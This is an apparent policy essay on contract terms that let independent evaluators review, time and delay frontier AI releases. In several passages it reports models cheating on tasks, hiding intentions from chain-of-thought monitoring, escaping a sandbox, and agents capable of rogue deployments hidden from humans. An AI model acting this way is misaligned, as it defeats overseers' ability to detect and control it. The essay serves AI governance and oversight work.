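The argument for binding power is that a developer under commercial pressure can ignore advice. By the time a reviewer objects, the company may have reserved computing capacity, briefed its customers and announced a date. A delay will mainly hurt the company, whereas a bad release would mainly harm other people. Homewood and colleagues accept that a company that makes no commitment to delay has little incentive to act on a reviewer's findings. Competition adds to the problem, as Anthropic concedes when it argues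 that developers who pause alone let the least careful set the pace.

Anthropic fixed the monitoring bug in a day, which supporters of advisory review could cite as evidence for their position. It is weak evidence of what a developer would do if a reviewer asked it to postpone a major launch, because the bug was probably easy to fix.

A developer that ignores a reviewer's public advice may lose customers. A bank or hospital, for example, may hesitate to buy a model that a respected reviewer has called unready. This pressure is weaker for some developers and some risks. Brundage and colleagues note that some developers do not prioritise business customers, or even outside release, and they doubt that market discipline is enough in an industry where profits may be years away. Customers also care most about the risks they run themselves. A company that buys a model to write software has little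 commercial reason to worry that somebody else might use it to make a weapon. For risks of this kind, a reviewer who can only publish objections may well fail to persuade the developer to delay.

### Objections to a private veto

A veto would give a private organisation power over a product that millions of people might want to use. Nobody elects the leaders of METR or Apollo Research, and a patient or programmer who had to wait for a better model could not appeal to them. Nobody elects the developer's executives either, and a reviewer with a veto could only block a release, not force one. But blocking a useful product also does harm, and a reviewer could favour one developer over its rivals.

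Making the reviewer accountable would be better. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would be a nonprofit that could inspect reviewers' work and revoke their accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Until frontier AI has such a body, a contract can at least require the reviewer to give written reasons and can name someone who may overrule the reviewer.

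Developers also know their own systems better than outsiders do. An outsider might mistake a quirk of a test for dangerous behaviour, or overlook a safeguard in another part of the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but not replace them. It cites internal teams' deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. The Forum was discussing outside assessment in general rather than vetoes, but its position counts against a veto, which would replace the company's governance at the moment of release.

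The Forum's members have an interest in keeping the final decision, but they are right that outside reviewers know less than the developer. Better access can narrow that gap. METR reported that some of the vulnerabilities it found during its exercise at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which an outsider had acquired in three weeks. The Forum also credits outsiders with challenging assumptions that internal teams overlook, and it lists treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety among the common errors. The engineers who built a model also have no special insight into how much risk the public should accept from it.

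Reviewers can also be wrong. The Forum notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and that their methods vary in quality. The field also has no agreed technical standards. A false alarm could keep a good model off the market for months. A missed danger might be worse, because the public could take the reviewer's consent as proof of safety.

The usual argument for letting a reviewer delay a release is that a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. If a reviewer wrongly holds up a model for two weeks, its users get it two weeks late, but a developer that wrongly publishes a model's weights cannot get the copies back. The difference is smaller for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards after launch, though it cannot undo harm that has already occurred. This argument is therefore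 strongest when the weights will be public.

A reviewer with more power may also learn less. Homewood and colleagues expect staff and managers to be more open with reviewers when the review is confidential, and they expect that delays could frustrate employees and reduce their support for the process. A developer that feared a veto might choose a gentler reviewer, define a narrower task or refuse a review. A negotiator can't eliminate these risks while review is voluntary, but can reduce them by letting the reviewer delay a release only for a short period and only over a short list of serious findings.

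These arguments suggest that a time-limited delay is the strongest power a private reviewer should have for now. It gives the developer a reason to deal with an objection before launch and limits the damage if the reviewer is mistaken. A named body should be able to override the objection and release the model anyway. Preferably, its members should not profit from the launch, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A developer that refuses any delay could still agree to answer objections in writing before release. An indefinite veto should be left to governments because it requires more public accountability than private reviewers have.

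### Whether a reviewer can afford to object

A right to object is worth little to a reviewer that would lose its income or access by using it. METR's financial position is fairly strong. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction, so no developer could bankrupt it by ending an engagement.

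METR is more vulnerable over access. It uses its free access to models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew this access, METR could probably afford to pay for the same models, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or the company's internal records. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its top priority was developing the science of evaluations, which did not require it to be an auditor. That statement is now two years old, but studying the most advanced agents still requires access to them. If an objection ended METR's relationship with a company, METR could therefore lose more than a single review.

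So far, METR does not seem to have lost its place at Anthropic because of its criticism. METR published its objection to the February Risk Report in May 2026, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September, and received employee-like access in October. This is encouraging, but METR had only criticised a document, and nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer that had just cost it two weeks of sales by delaying a release.

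Commercial ties are harder to manage than free model access. Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, has other business with Anthropic. Even if Faculty's researchers are honest, a finding that delayed a launch could cost Accenture much more than the fee for the review. Disclosing the tie helps readers judge the report, but it doesn't remove the pressure on the researchers writing it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, would bar organisations with such ties if the other business is significant. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

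- Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and do not pay them according to what they find.
- Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms. They can speak promptly and without filtering to the board, and the developer has only a limited time to request narrow redactions.
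- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and can count on funding even after unflattering findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit from these conditions, though many others are academics with no such stake. The letter does not ask for power over releases, but its conditions are a good test of whether a reviewer could use that power. Protection from retaliation matters most for this, because a developer has much more reason to punish a reviewer for delaying a launch than for writing a critical paragraph. Using several reviewers also helps, since a developer that drops one still has to deal with the rest.

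Brundage and colleagues would go further on how auditors are paid. They report that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also advise audit firms not to depend heavily on one client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point at which a client threatens its independence. A specialist AI reviewer could easily get more than that from one client, because there are so few frontier developers.

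Individual reviewers may also be reluctant to delay a developer's most important product if they hope to work for that developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, and rotation between reviews so that evaluators do not grow too close to its staff. Both measures are hard to apply in a field with so few experts. Where rotation is impractical, Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' colleagues who do not work inside the company check the findings occasionally.

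### What bank examiners have that private reviewers lack

Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to bank examiners fits the physical arrangement well. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners on site continuously at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. But a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them after a bad report. The law gives the agency both its right to enter and its power to order changes.

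The agency gets most of its budget from fees it charges the banks. This would look alarming in a private reviewer, but a bank cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes an examiner's conclusions. Reviewers of AI companies are in nearly the opposite position. METR takes no money from developers, but it depends on them to keep giving it access.

Legal authority also comes with checks on its use. The agency is part of the government, and a bank can contest its orders at a hearing and in court. A private reviewer with a veto would face no such checks unless the contract created them.

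Other inspectors have even more direct control. American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so a plant that excluded its inspector would have to stop work. As far as the published terms show, an AI developer can exclude an embedded evaluator and still launch its model.

A contract can make up for part of this difference. It could guarantee the reviewer access for several releases or several years, let the developer end the arrangement early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach, and require the developer to publish the reason. The developer could not then drop the reviewer before the next launch for objecting, though it could still choose a more accommodating one when the contract ended.

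## Setting the timetable so that the review ends before launch

Even a reviewer with secure access and funding can influence a launch only by finishing before it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments have come out weeks or months after the release of models they covered. Tests of a new model are more often ready by launch day, but the testers may get only a few days to run them. A negotiator therefore has to settle when the reviewer receives the model and the risk assessment, when it must deliver its opinion, and which event can't happen until then.

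### How late outside reviews arrive

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take harmful actions of their own accord. The report and METR's review of it came out on 28 October, more than five months after the launch.

The next two reviews also came after launch. On 12 March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, weeks after the model became public. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated-research section of the February Risk Report, in which the most capable model covered was also Opus 4.6.

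METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared on time, on 26 June. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations that same day, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and to the public on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* (2026).

| What METR examined | Model release | Company's report | METR's publication | Lag |
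|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 22 May 2025 (Opus 4) | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 159 days after release |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Weeks before the review | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days after the company's report |
| Automated-research section, February 2026 Risk Report | As above | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | More than two months after release |
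| Misalignment section, August 2026 Risk Report | Several models, as of 15 July 2026 | August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days after the coverage date |
| Automated-research section, August 2026 Risk Report | Several models, as of 15 July 2026 | August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days after the coverage date |
| GPT-5.6 Sol itself | 26 June 2026 (limited); 9 July 2026 (public) | Not applicable | 26 June 2026 | None; 13 days before public release |

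Much of the delay in reviewing Opus 4 came before the review started. METR began its official review on 20 August, 90 days after the launch, and took another 69 days, so even a faster reviewer would have finished late. Bowman and colleagues wrote their report about models that Anthropic had already deployed, as practice for possible future obligations, so nobody was relying on it for the launch decision.

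The review of the Opus 4.6 report went much faster. METR received a draft on 11 February, asked for more information on over two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft review after 14 days (METR, 2026). Anthropic took six days to revise its report, and METR took one day to update the review. Anthropic spent the remaining eight of the 29 days on publication review, checking the text for confidential information. That is a long time for this step, and a developer could probably shorten it by agreeing on the categories of redaction beforehand and having someone ready to do the check.

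METR's review of the automated-research section took 63 days, from receiving supporting material to publication. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received the material on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the finished versions on 27 April. Publication took another 11 days. Based on this timeline, a developer should allow one to two months for a review of a written risk assessment.

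A review that finishes on time can still produce an unclear result. METR tried to estimate how long a software task would have to take a person for GPT-5.6 Sol to complete it only half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's many cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither estimate robust and relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It did not blame a lack of time, but a reviewer who finds a problem like this a few days before launch has little chance to design better tasks.

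### Why reviews come late

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and each fix produces a version that the testers have not seen. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the developer decides on release. If an early round overruns and the launch date stays the same, the last round gets whatever time is left, even though it tests the version people will actually use.

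The launch date usually stays the same because developers watch their rivals' releases and a reviewer who wants two more weeks has little to bargain with. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He thinks only legal mandates would change this. A contract can help a little sooner than legislation, but mainly for reviewers whom the developer would be embarrassed to lose.

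Other reviews seem late only when compared with a launch they were never meant to precede. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, came out 49 and 65 days after the September system card for Mythos 5.1. They may still have been useful to Anthropic, which was training new models at the time. But a customer who sees that METR "reviewed Anthropic's risks" that autumn could easily assume METR had approved the September release.

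### How much time testers get

The clearest public case of a shortened test is SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reports, citing SecureBio's disclosure, that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, and then got only four business days (six calendar days). The disclosure compares this with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio got.

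The narrower scope matters more than the missing day, because readers cannot allow for a danger that the tester never looked for. A tester with less time repeats fewer runs and is less sure of the results, but readers can take that into account if they know about it.

Astra's timetable also suggests that a developer may slow a release without giving every outside tester more time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated Friday 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing in response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out nearly four weeks later, on 3 September. OpenAI may have had good reasons for giving SecureBio so little of that period. SecureBio tests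 biology, not cyber, and a near-final checkpoint may not have existed until late August. But even if SecureBio had started on the Monday after the announcement, 20 business days would have run until 4 September, the day after the system card came out. To meet the AEF-1 guidance, a developer has to plan outside tests well before it knows exactly when it will launch.

SecureBio's experience with GPT-5.5 was similar to that with Astra. SecureBio (2026) reports that it had two checkpoints of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is six weekdays. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects this to get worse. The evaluator also has to find staff, connect its tools to the model and write up the results in those two weeks, which leaves less time for testing.

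Reviewers of a risk assessment need time for a different reason: the developer's first answer to a question may be wrong. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic how much training had put pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought, since a model that learns to keep its written reasoning looking harmless may hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers could not count on completing such an exchange in four days.

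OpenAI revised the alignment section of the Astra system card six days after publishing it, to explain how the tests related to the model's training. It also expanded on the limits of the work, including that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A reviewer who had the draft a week or two before launch could have asked for both changes.

If a test has to be short, the reviewer can at least publish how long it lasted. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, discloses which model configurations it used and for how long, and says in its public report if its access was insufficient. A negotiator should secure the right to publish these facts even if the developer refuses everything else, because readers cannot interpret a reassuring result without them.

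### Counting the days under Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a timetable for outside review. If the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive a Risk Report on day 0, the reviewer receives it by day 7. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt, so they may arrive as late as day 37.

Suppose Anthropic launches a model on day 14 and the report covers that model. The reviewer may have had the report for only a week by then, and its comments could come up to 23 days after the launch. If the reviewer needed 63 days, as METR did for the automated-research section of the February report, the comments would come on day 70, 56 days after the launch. Anthropic could avoid the problem by waiting until day 37 to launch, but the policy does not require it to.

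The wait can be longer for models Anthropic releases between reports. If a model is released just after one coverage date, the next full report may be about half a year away, and outside comments may take another month or more after that.

The simplest fix would be to reverse the order and send the report to the reviewer 30 days before the board receives it. The directors could then read the report and the review together, and a launch on day 14 would come after the review. Anthropic already hopes to move to this order, and it "may require this later". However, the reviewer would be commenting on a draft that Anthropic's staff might still change. METR handles this problem fairly well by issuing one review of the original text and another of the revised text.

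### Testing an earlier checkpoint

A reviewer can begin weeks before the final model exists if the developer shares an earlier checkpoint. This works best for testing what a model knows and can do, because late adjustments to how it talks and what it refuses are less likely to change those things. Behaviour is harder to judge in advance. Early snapshots of Opus 4 showed a "deceptive AI" persona, and METR had to ask Anthropic how it had mitigated this and with what effect. A reviewer who saw only those snapshots might have reported a problem that the final model no longer had, though it would be worse to clear an early version that later training made more dangerous.

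Developers and reviewers can also disagree about how much has changed. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to differ dramatically. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too significant for the older model's behaviour to offer strong assurance about the newer one. Two checkpoints of one model usually differ less than two models do, but a developer and a reviewer could still disagree in this way about checkpoints two days before launch, with no time to settle it.

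It is therefore better to agree in advance how to test for differences between the early checkpoint and the release candidate. The reviewer runs its full set of tests on the early checkpoint and chooses a few that are quick and likely to reveal a change. When the release candidate is ready, the developer lists everything it has altered since. UK AISI's suggestions for when to retest deployed models are a useful starting point for this list: new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for particular fields, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and new ways for users to draw out the model's abilities. The reviewer then repeats the chosen tests on the release candidate and adds others for anything new on the list. If a score moves by more than an agreed margin, or the developer has added a substantial round of training, the reviewer reruns the full set.

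Reviewers have to test safeguards last because safeguards are part of the finished product. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities before release with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, and tested the safeguards only after the limited release. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best performers on the same test refuse more than 90%. Reviewers would miss a weakness like this if the timetable reserved no days for testing the release candidate, however early the other tests began.

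Under this approach, the developer pays for some tests twice, and outsiders have access to an unreleased model for longer, which gives attackers more opportunities. The reviewer also has to trust the developer about which version it will ship. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". A contract could require the developer to confirm at launch that the released model is the one the reviewer tested, or to publish any differences.

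### Embedded reviewers and movable launch dates

Embedded evaluators can start before anyone has chosen a launch date, and they need to learn the company's systems only once. Apollo Research makes a related argument for outside review of training runs, though it accepts that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. It argues that detecting scheming takes skills developers do not need for building products, and that an outside organisation can spread the effort of acquiring them over several developers. Apollo adds that this only works if such reviews become normal rather than a one-off with a single company.

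However, good access does not guarantee timely findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR's review of 5 November followed an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says the company gave METR sensitive data and interviews with its researchers. He describes the project as separate from the embedded evaluators, who may be quicker. They will still need a deadline for giving an opinion on a particular model, or it could easily launch before they finish their research.

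Another remedy is to count the launch date from the day the reviewer receives everything it needs. For example, the contract could bar release until 20 business days after the reviewer has the release candidate, a version without safeguards and the draft risk assessment. If OpenAI and SecureBio had agreed to a term like this for Astra, losing a day of access would have delayed the launch by a day instead of shortening the test. The developer would have a reason to deliver on time, because delivering late would delay its own launch.

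Moving the launch can do the developer serious harm, because a rival may launch first and customers may have planned around the original date. The developer would also be tempted to start the review period by calling an early checkpoint the release candidate, then go on changing the model. The contract should therefore specify which changes restart the review period and how much of it they add back. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that the practical obstacles can be overcome and that a frontier developer can move a launch by weeks when its own test results worry it. A movable date protects only the reviewer's time, so the contract should separately specify whether an objection postpones the launch further.

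### Interim opinions and staged releases

If the developer will not move the date, the reviewer can give a short opinion before launch and publish its full report later. METR's dates suggest that a reviewer can identify the main objections to a risk assessment in two or three weeks. METR had a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report after 14 days and a list of disagreements with the February Risk Report after 19, although its finished review of the February report appeared more than six weeks after that list. The short opinion could take a page or two and state which version the reviewer examined and for how long, which of the developer's conclusions it doubts, and what it has not yet examined.

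Developers already publish provisional judgements faster than this. On 7 August OpenAI announced a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September it published a further update on Astra's cyber capabilities and remaining risks, leaving the details of its testing for the system card at launch. Both statements came from OpenAI rather than an outside reviewer, but if a company can tell the public about a serious unresolved risk overnight, it can hardly object that a reviewer's two pages are premature.

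The main drawback of an early opinion is that it will sometimes be wrong. METR dropped or softened several objections to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic supplied more information. If METR had published them immediately, critics might have kept repeating points it no longer held. Leaving out objections is also risky, since the public may read an interim opinion without them as approval. The reviewer can reduce both problems by listing open questions separately from disagreements and by giving a date for the full report.

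In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a small group and widens access later. GPT-5.6 Sol had 13 days between its limited and public releases, which was enough for a short safeguard test but less than the 20 business days in AEF-1. Staging gives the reviewer more time, but it adds influence only if the second stage depends on the review's result. SecureBio's report does not mention any refusal rate that OpenAI had to reach before opening the model to everyone.

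Staging a release also gives reviewers some evidence of how the model behaves in use. METR acknowledged in March that it was more confident in its conclusions about Opus 4.6 because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In May, it said of the automated-research section that, without evidence from outside the Risk Report, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues as critical. A review that ends before launch cannot draw on weeks of public use, so developers who agree to one should expect harder questions and plan to supply better evidence of their own. A limited release can provide only some of that evidence, because a few trusted organisations will not misuse a model in all the ways that the public might.

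### Which event should wait for the review

So far "launch" has meant public release, but some of the risks begin earlier. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public uses them. Before a launch, a company's own agents may already write much of its code, have access to its computing systems and help to train their successors.

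METR has since found evidence for the concern. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

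A test just before launch is badly suited to assessing the risk of misalignment. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model seemed better behaved, it might have improved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which through traditional pre-deployment testing, because distinguishing the two requires deep access to the company's internal systems. It thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release.

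Requiring review only before public release might also make the problem worse. Suppose a developer must wait six weeks before selling a model but can use it internally at once. It then has a reason to keep its strongest models to itself, especially if they speed up its research. Outsiders would then know less about the most capable systems. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic already gets much of its acceleration from unreleased models, and that staff using the most capable of them estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. Self-reported figures like this are unreliable, but even a much smaller gain would make internal use attractive.

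Requiring outside review before internal deployment creates other difficulties. Developers have to use a model to some extent before they can test it, and researchers may try dozens of checkpoints that never become products. If every checkpoint needed an outside review, research would slow down greatly and the few available reviewers would have no time for anything else. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach, because there would be no public launch to alert them.

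The gate therefore needs a narrower trigger, and Anthropic's policy contains one. The company's Risk Reports must cover, among others, any internal model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". When Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model can be in use throughout that time, because the policy only requires a report after the fact. A stricter contract could use the same trigger but require an outside opinion before the large-scale use begins, while exempting small experiments. UK AISI suggests another possible trigger, under which a model would be tested when it exceeds the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, even during training.

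Developers can restrict internal use. Axios reports that, while expanding its tests of Astra, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI chose to do this itself, but the episode makes it harder to argue that internal work can never be paused.

Which event should wait for the review probably depends on the risk. For misuse by customers, such as help with a biological weapon, the review should end before the first release to people outside the company or, for open models, before the weights are published. For loss of control, it should end before large-scale internal use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* accordingly proposes studying a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up its research. A developer that agrees to make only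 one event wait for review will most likely choose public release. The contract should then at least require the developer to tell the reviewer when large-scale internal use begins.

### A six-week schedule

Starting the review at internal deployment would also make it easier to finish before launch. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally 42 days before it published the model's system card. A review that began on the first of those days could have taken 20 business days and still left two weeks for fixes, if the internal version was close to the final one.

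The schedule below uses illustrative intervals to fit a review into the same 42 days. The 14 days for the main disagreements and the eight days for the confidentiality check match METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. Those steps took 19 and 11 days for the automated-research section, so a cautious developer would add about a week.

| Days before launch | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Sends a near-final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the draft risk assessment | Starts capability tests and sends questions |
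| 28 | Starts answering objections | Sends its main disagreements |
| 21 | Sends the release candidate, a list of changes and the revised assessment | Repeats selected tests and attacks the safeguards |
| 10 | Starts checking the opinion for confidential details | Sends its opinion to the developer and to whoever approves the launch |
| 2 | Finishes the check | Publishes its opinion, marked as interim if work remains |
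| 0 | Launches, if the release candidate has not materially changed | Continues any unfinished tests |

If the developer delivers anything late, every later date should move back too. The 11 days for testing the release candidate are the tightest part of the schedule. A developer that expects to change the model substantially at that stage should start earlier or plan a limited release first.

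## Writing a clause that lets a reviewer delay a release

A reviewer that keeps to this schedule delivers its opinion ten days before launch, but the developer can launch on the planned date regardless of the opinion. To change that, the contract must include a procedure for delaying the release. The parties can borrow from proposals for government review of AI models and from the American rules for drug trials.

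### What triggers a delay and who may ask for one

The contract should first specify which models it covers. Lawmakers often set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which a developer can measure and knows in advance. The AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that later training can make a model more capable without pushing it over such a threshold. A private contract can be more flexible and could cover any model that beats the developer's last reviewed model by an agreed margin on agreed tests, along with major updates to models already on sale.

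The trigger is the kind of finding that entitles the reviewer to delay the release. A broad trigger, such as "a serious safety concern", covers dangers that neither side predicted when they signed the contract. But the developer can't tell beforehand what would hold up its launch, and the two sides may spend the whole delay arguing about whether the concern is serious. A narrow trigger, such as a particular score on a particular test, is easy to apply but misses anything the test does not measure.

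If the contract uses scores, the parties should agree on thresholds for it rather than simply copy the developer's. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds that leave an adequate margin of safety and that people outside the company help to set. For example, if a developer would require stronger safeguards for a model that scored 0.80 on a virology task, the clause might let the reviewer object at 0.70. The margin allows for errors in the test but causes more false alarms.

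The trigger should also cover gaps in the developer's argument. A clause that required proof of danger would have excluded METR's objection to Anthropic's February Risk Report, which concerned such a gap. A reasonable compromise is to allow an objection when the reviewer can get past a safeguard that the risk assessment relies on, or when the evidence does not support a conclusion that the release depends on.

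The parties then have to decide who may object. If the developer uses several reviewers, it is better to let each one object alone within its own field. The developer may want to require a majority, which would reduce false alarms, but the biology specialist may be the only reviewer able to recognise a biological danger, and reviewers who test for deception could outvote it without understanding the evidence. To check the quality of an objection, a second senior person at the reviewer's organisation who did not work on the review can also sign it.

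The developer's employees may know about a problem before any outsider does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause in a single large project to build highly capable AI. A developer may not want to give thousands of employees that power over a commercial launch. It could instead let them take evidence to the reviewer in confidence, and the reviewer would decide whether to object.

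### What the reviewer has to show

A delay costs the developer money from the first day, so the developer can fairly ask the reviewer for more than a suspicion, but not for proof that the release would cause harm. If the concern is a weak safeguard, a good standard of evidence is an attack that the developer can repeat on the release candidate by following the reviewer's instructions. The two sides can check within a day whether the attack works, though they may still disagree about how much it matters.

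Objections about a model's intentions need a different standard, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well during it. The reviewer could name the conclusion it doubts, explain why the evidence falls short, and describe a test or document that would help settle the question. If no such test is possible within the period, a short delay will not help, and the reviewer should publish its disagreement instead.

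In every objection, the reviewer should also identify the exact version tested and state what would resolve the problem. Without a stated remedy, the developer might use the delay to fix something else. The objection may contain instructions for a working attack, so the reviewer should send the full text only to the people who need it.

### What the delay freezes

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A delay clause could let a reviewer delay either move, or stop a model after it has moved.

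Freezing only the public release is the simplest choice and the easiest for outsiders to check, but it can backfire. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. In its account, the danger comes when a company lets a misaligned model automate its research, because that model can influence its successors' goals. A check at the public launch of a later model may then be too late, and the company gains power over everyone else during the delay.

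The post is tentative, and it says that holding back a model probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse in the short term. Its main example is a much longer delay than those considered here, since Anthropic had by then kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months. A ten-day freeze would widen the gap between internal and public models only slightly. The argument is a good reason to keep delays short and to freeze internal use when the objection is about internal use.

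In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a stricter rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their internal research. A delay clause based on this rule would prevent a developer from benefiting from a model internally while its release was delayed. The rule is also simple. But it would put the developer in even more of a hurry to release the model, and the developer would put more pressure on any reviewer who tried to delay it.

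Most of these problems can be avoided if the scope of the freeze, like the timing of the review, depends on the objection. An objection about misuse would stop only the outside release, while one about loss of control would also stop large-scale autonomous use inside the company. In both cases the developer must be free to test and repair the model, because the delay is meant to allow time for a fix.

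In a staged release, some customers already have the model when a reviewer objects, and withdrawing it could badly disrupt their work. De Mooy describes a 19-day government shutdown of Anthropic's models, during which customers discovered that a critical supplier could disappear without warning. The clause should normally stop the developer from adding users but let existing users keep access, with an exception for a flaw that people are already exploiting.

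### How long it lasts and what ends it early

According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives at least 20 business days for a full evaluation, the same figure as AEF-1. A delay can be shorter because it concerns one problem that the reviewer has already found. For example, Anthropic and METR took a week to revise the Opus 4.6 report and the review of it. Adding a safeguard might take longer than revising text, so ten calendar days with one possible extension seems a sensible starting point.

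The clause also has to say when the ten days begin. De Mooy criticises the US government's handling of GPT-5.6 because nobody had defined when the clock started, what would justify an extension or what would happen when the time ran out. The period could begin on the planned launch date, which would guarantee ten days of delay, or on the day the developer receives the objection. Starting on receipt is better because it rewards early warnings. If an objection arrives ten days before launch and the developer fixes the problem in time, the release is not delayed.

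For example, METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. METR did not try to delay the launch, but if it had objected on the day it shared those results, a ten-day freeze would have moved the release from 7 August to 11 August. The clause can require a reviewer to object within two days of confirming a finding, so that it doesn't hold the objection until just before the release.

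A delay should end as soon as the reviewer withdraws the objection or the developer fixes the problem, but standards for what counts as fixed are hard to find. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* describes how OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model that had got around its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), then restored access weeks later. The essay reports a long search for any framework that states what must be true before a company resumes. Apart from standards for protecting model weights, it found mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level".

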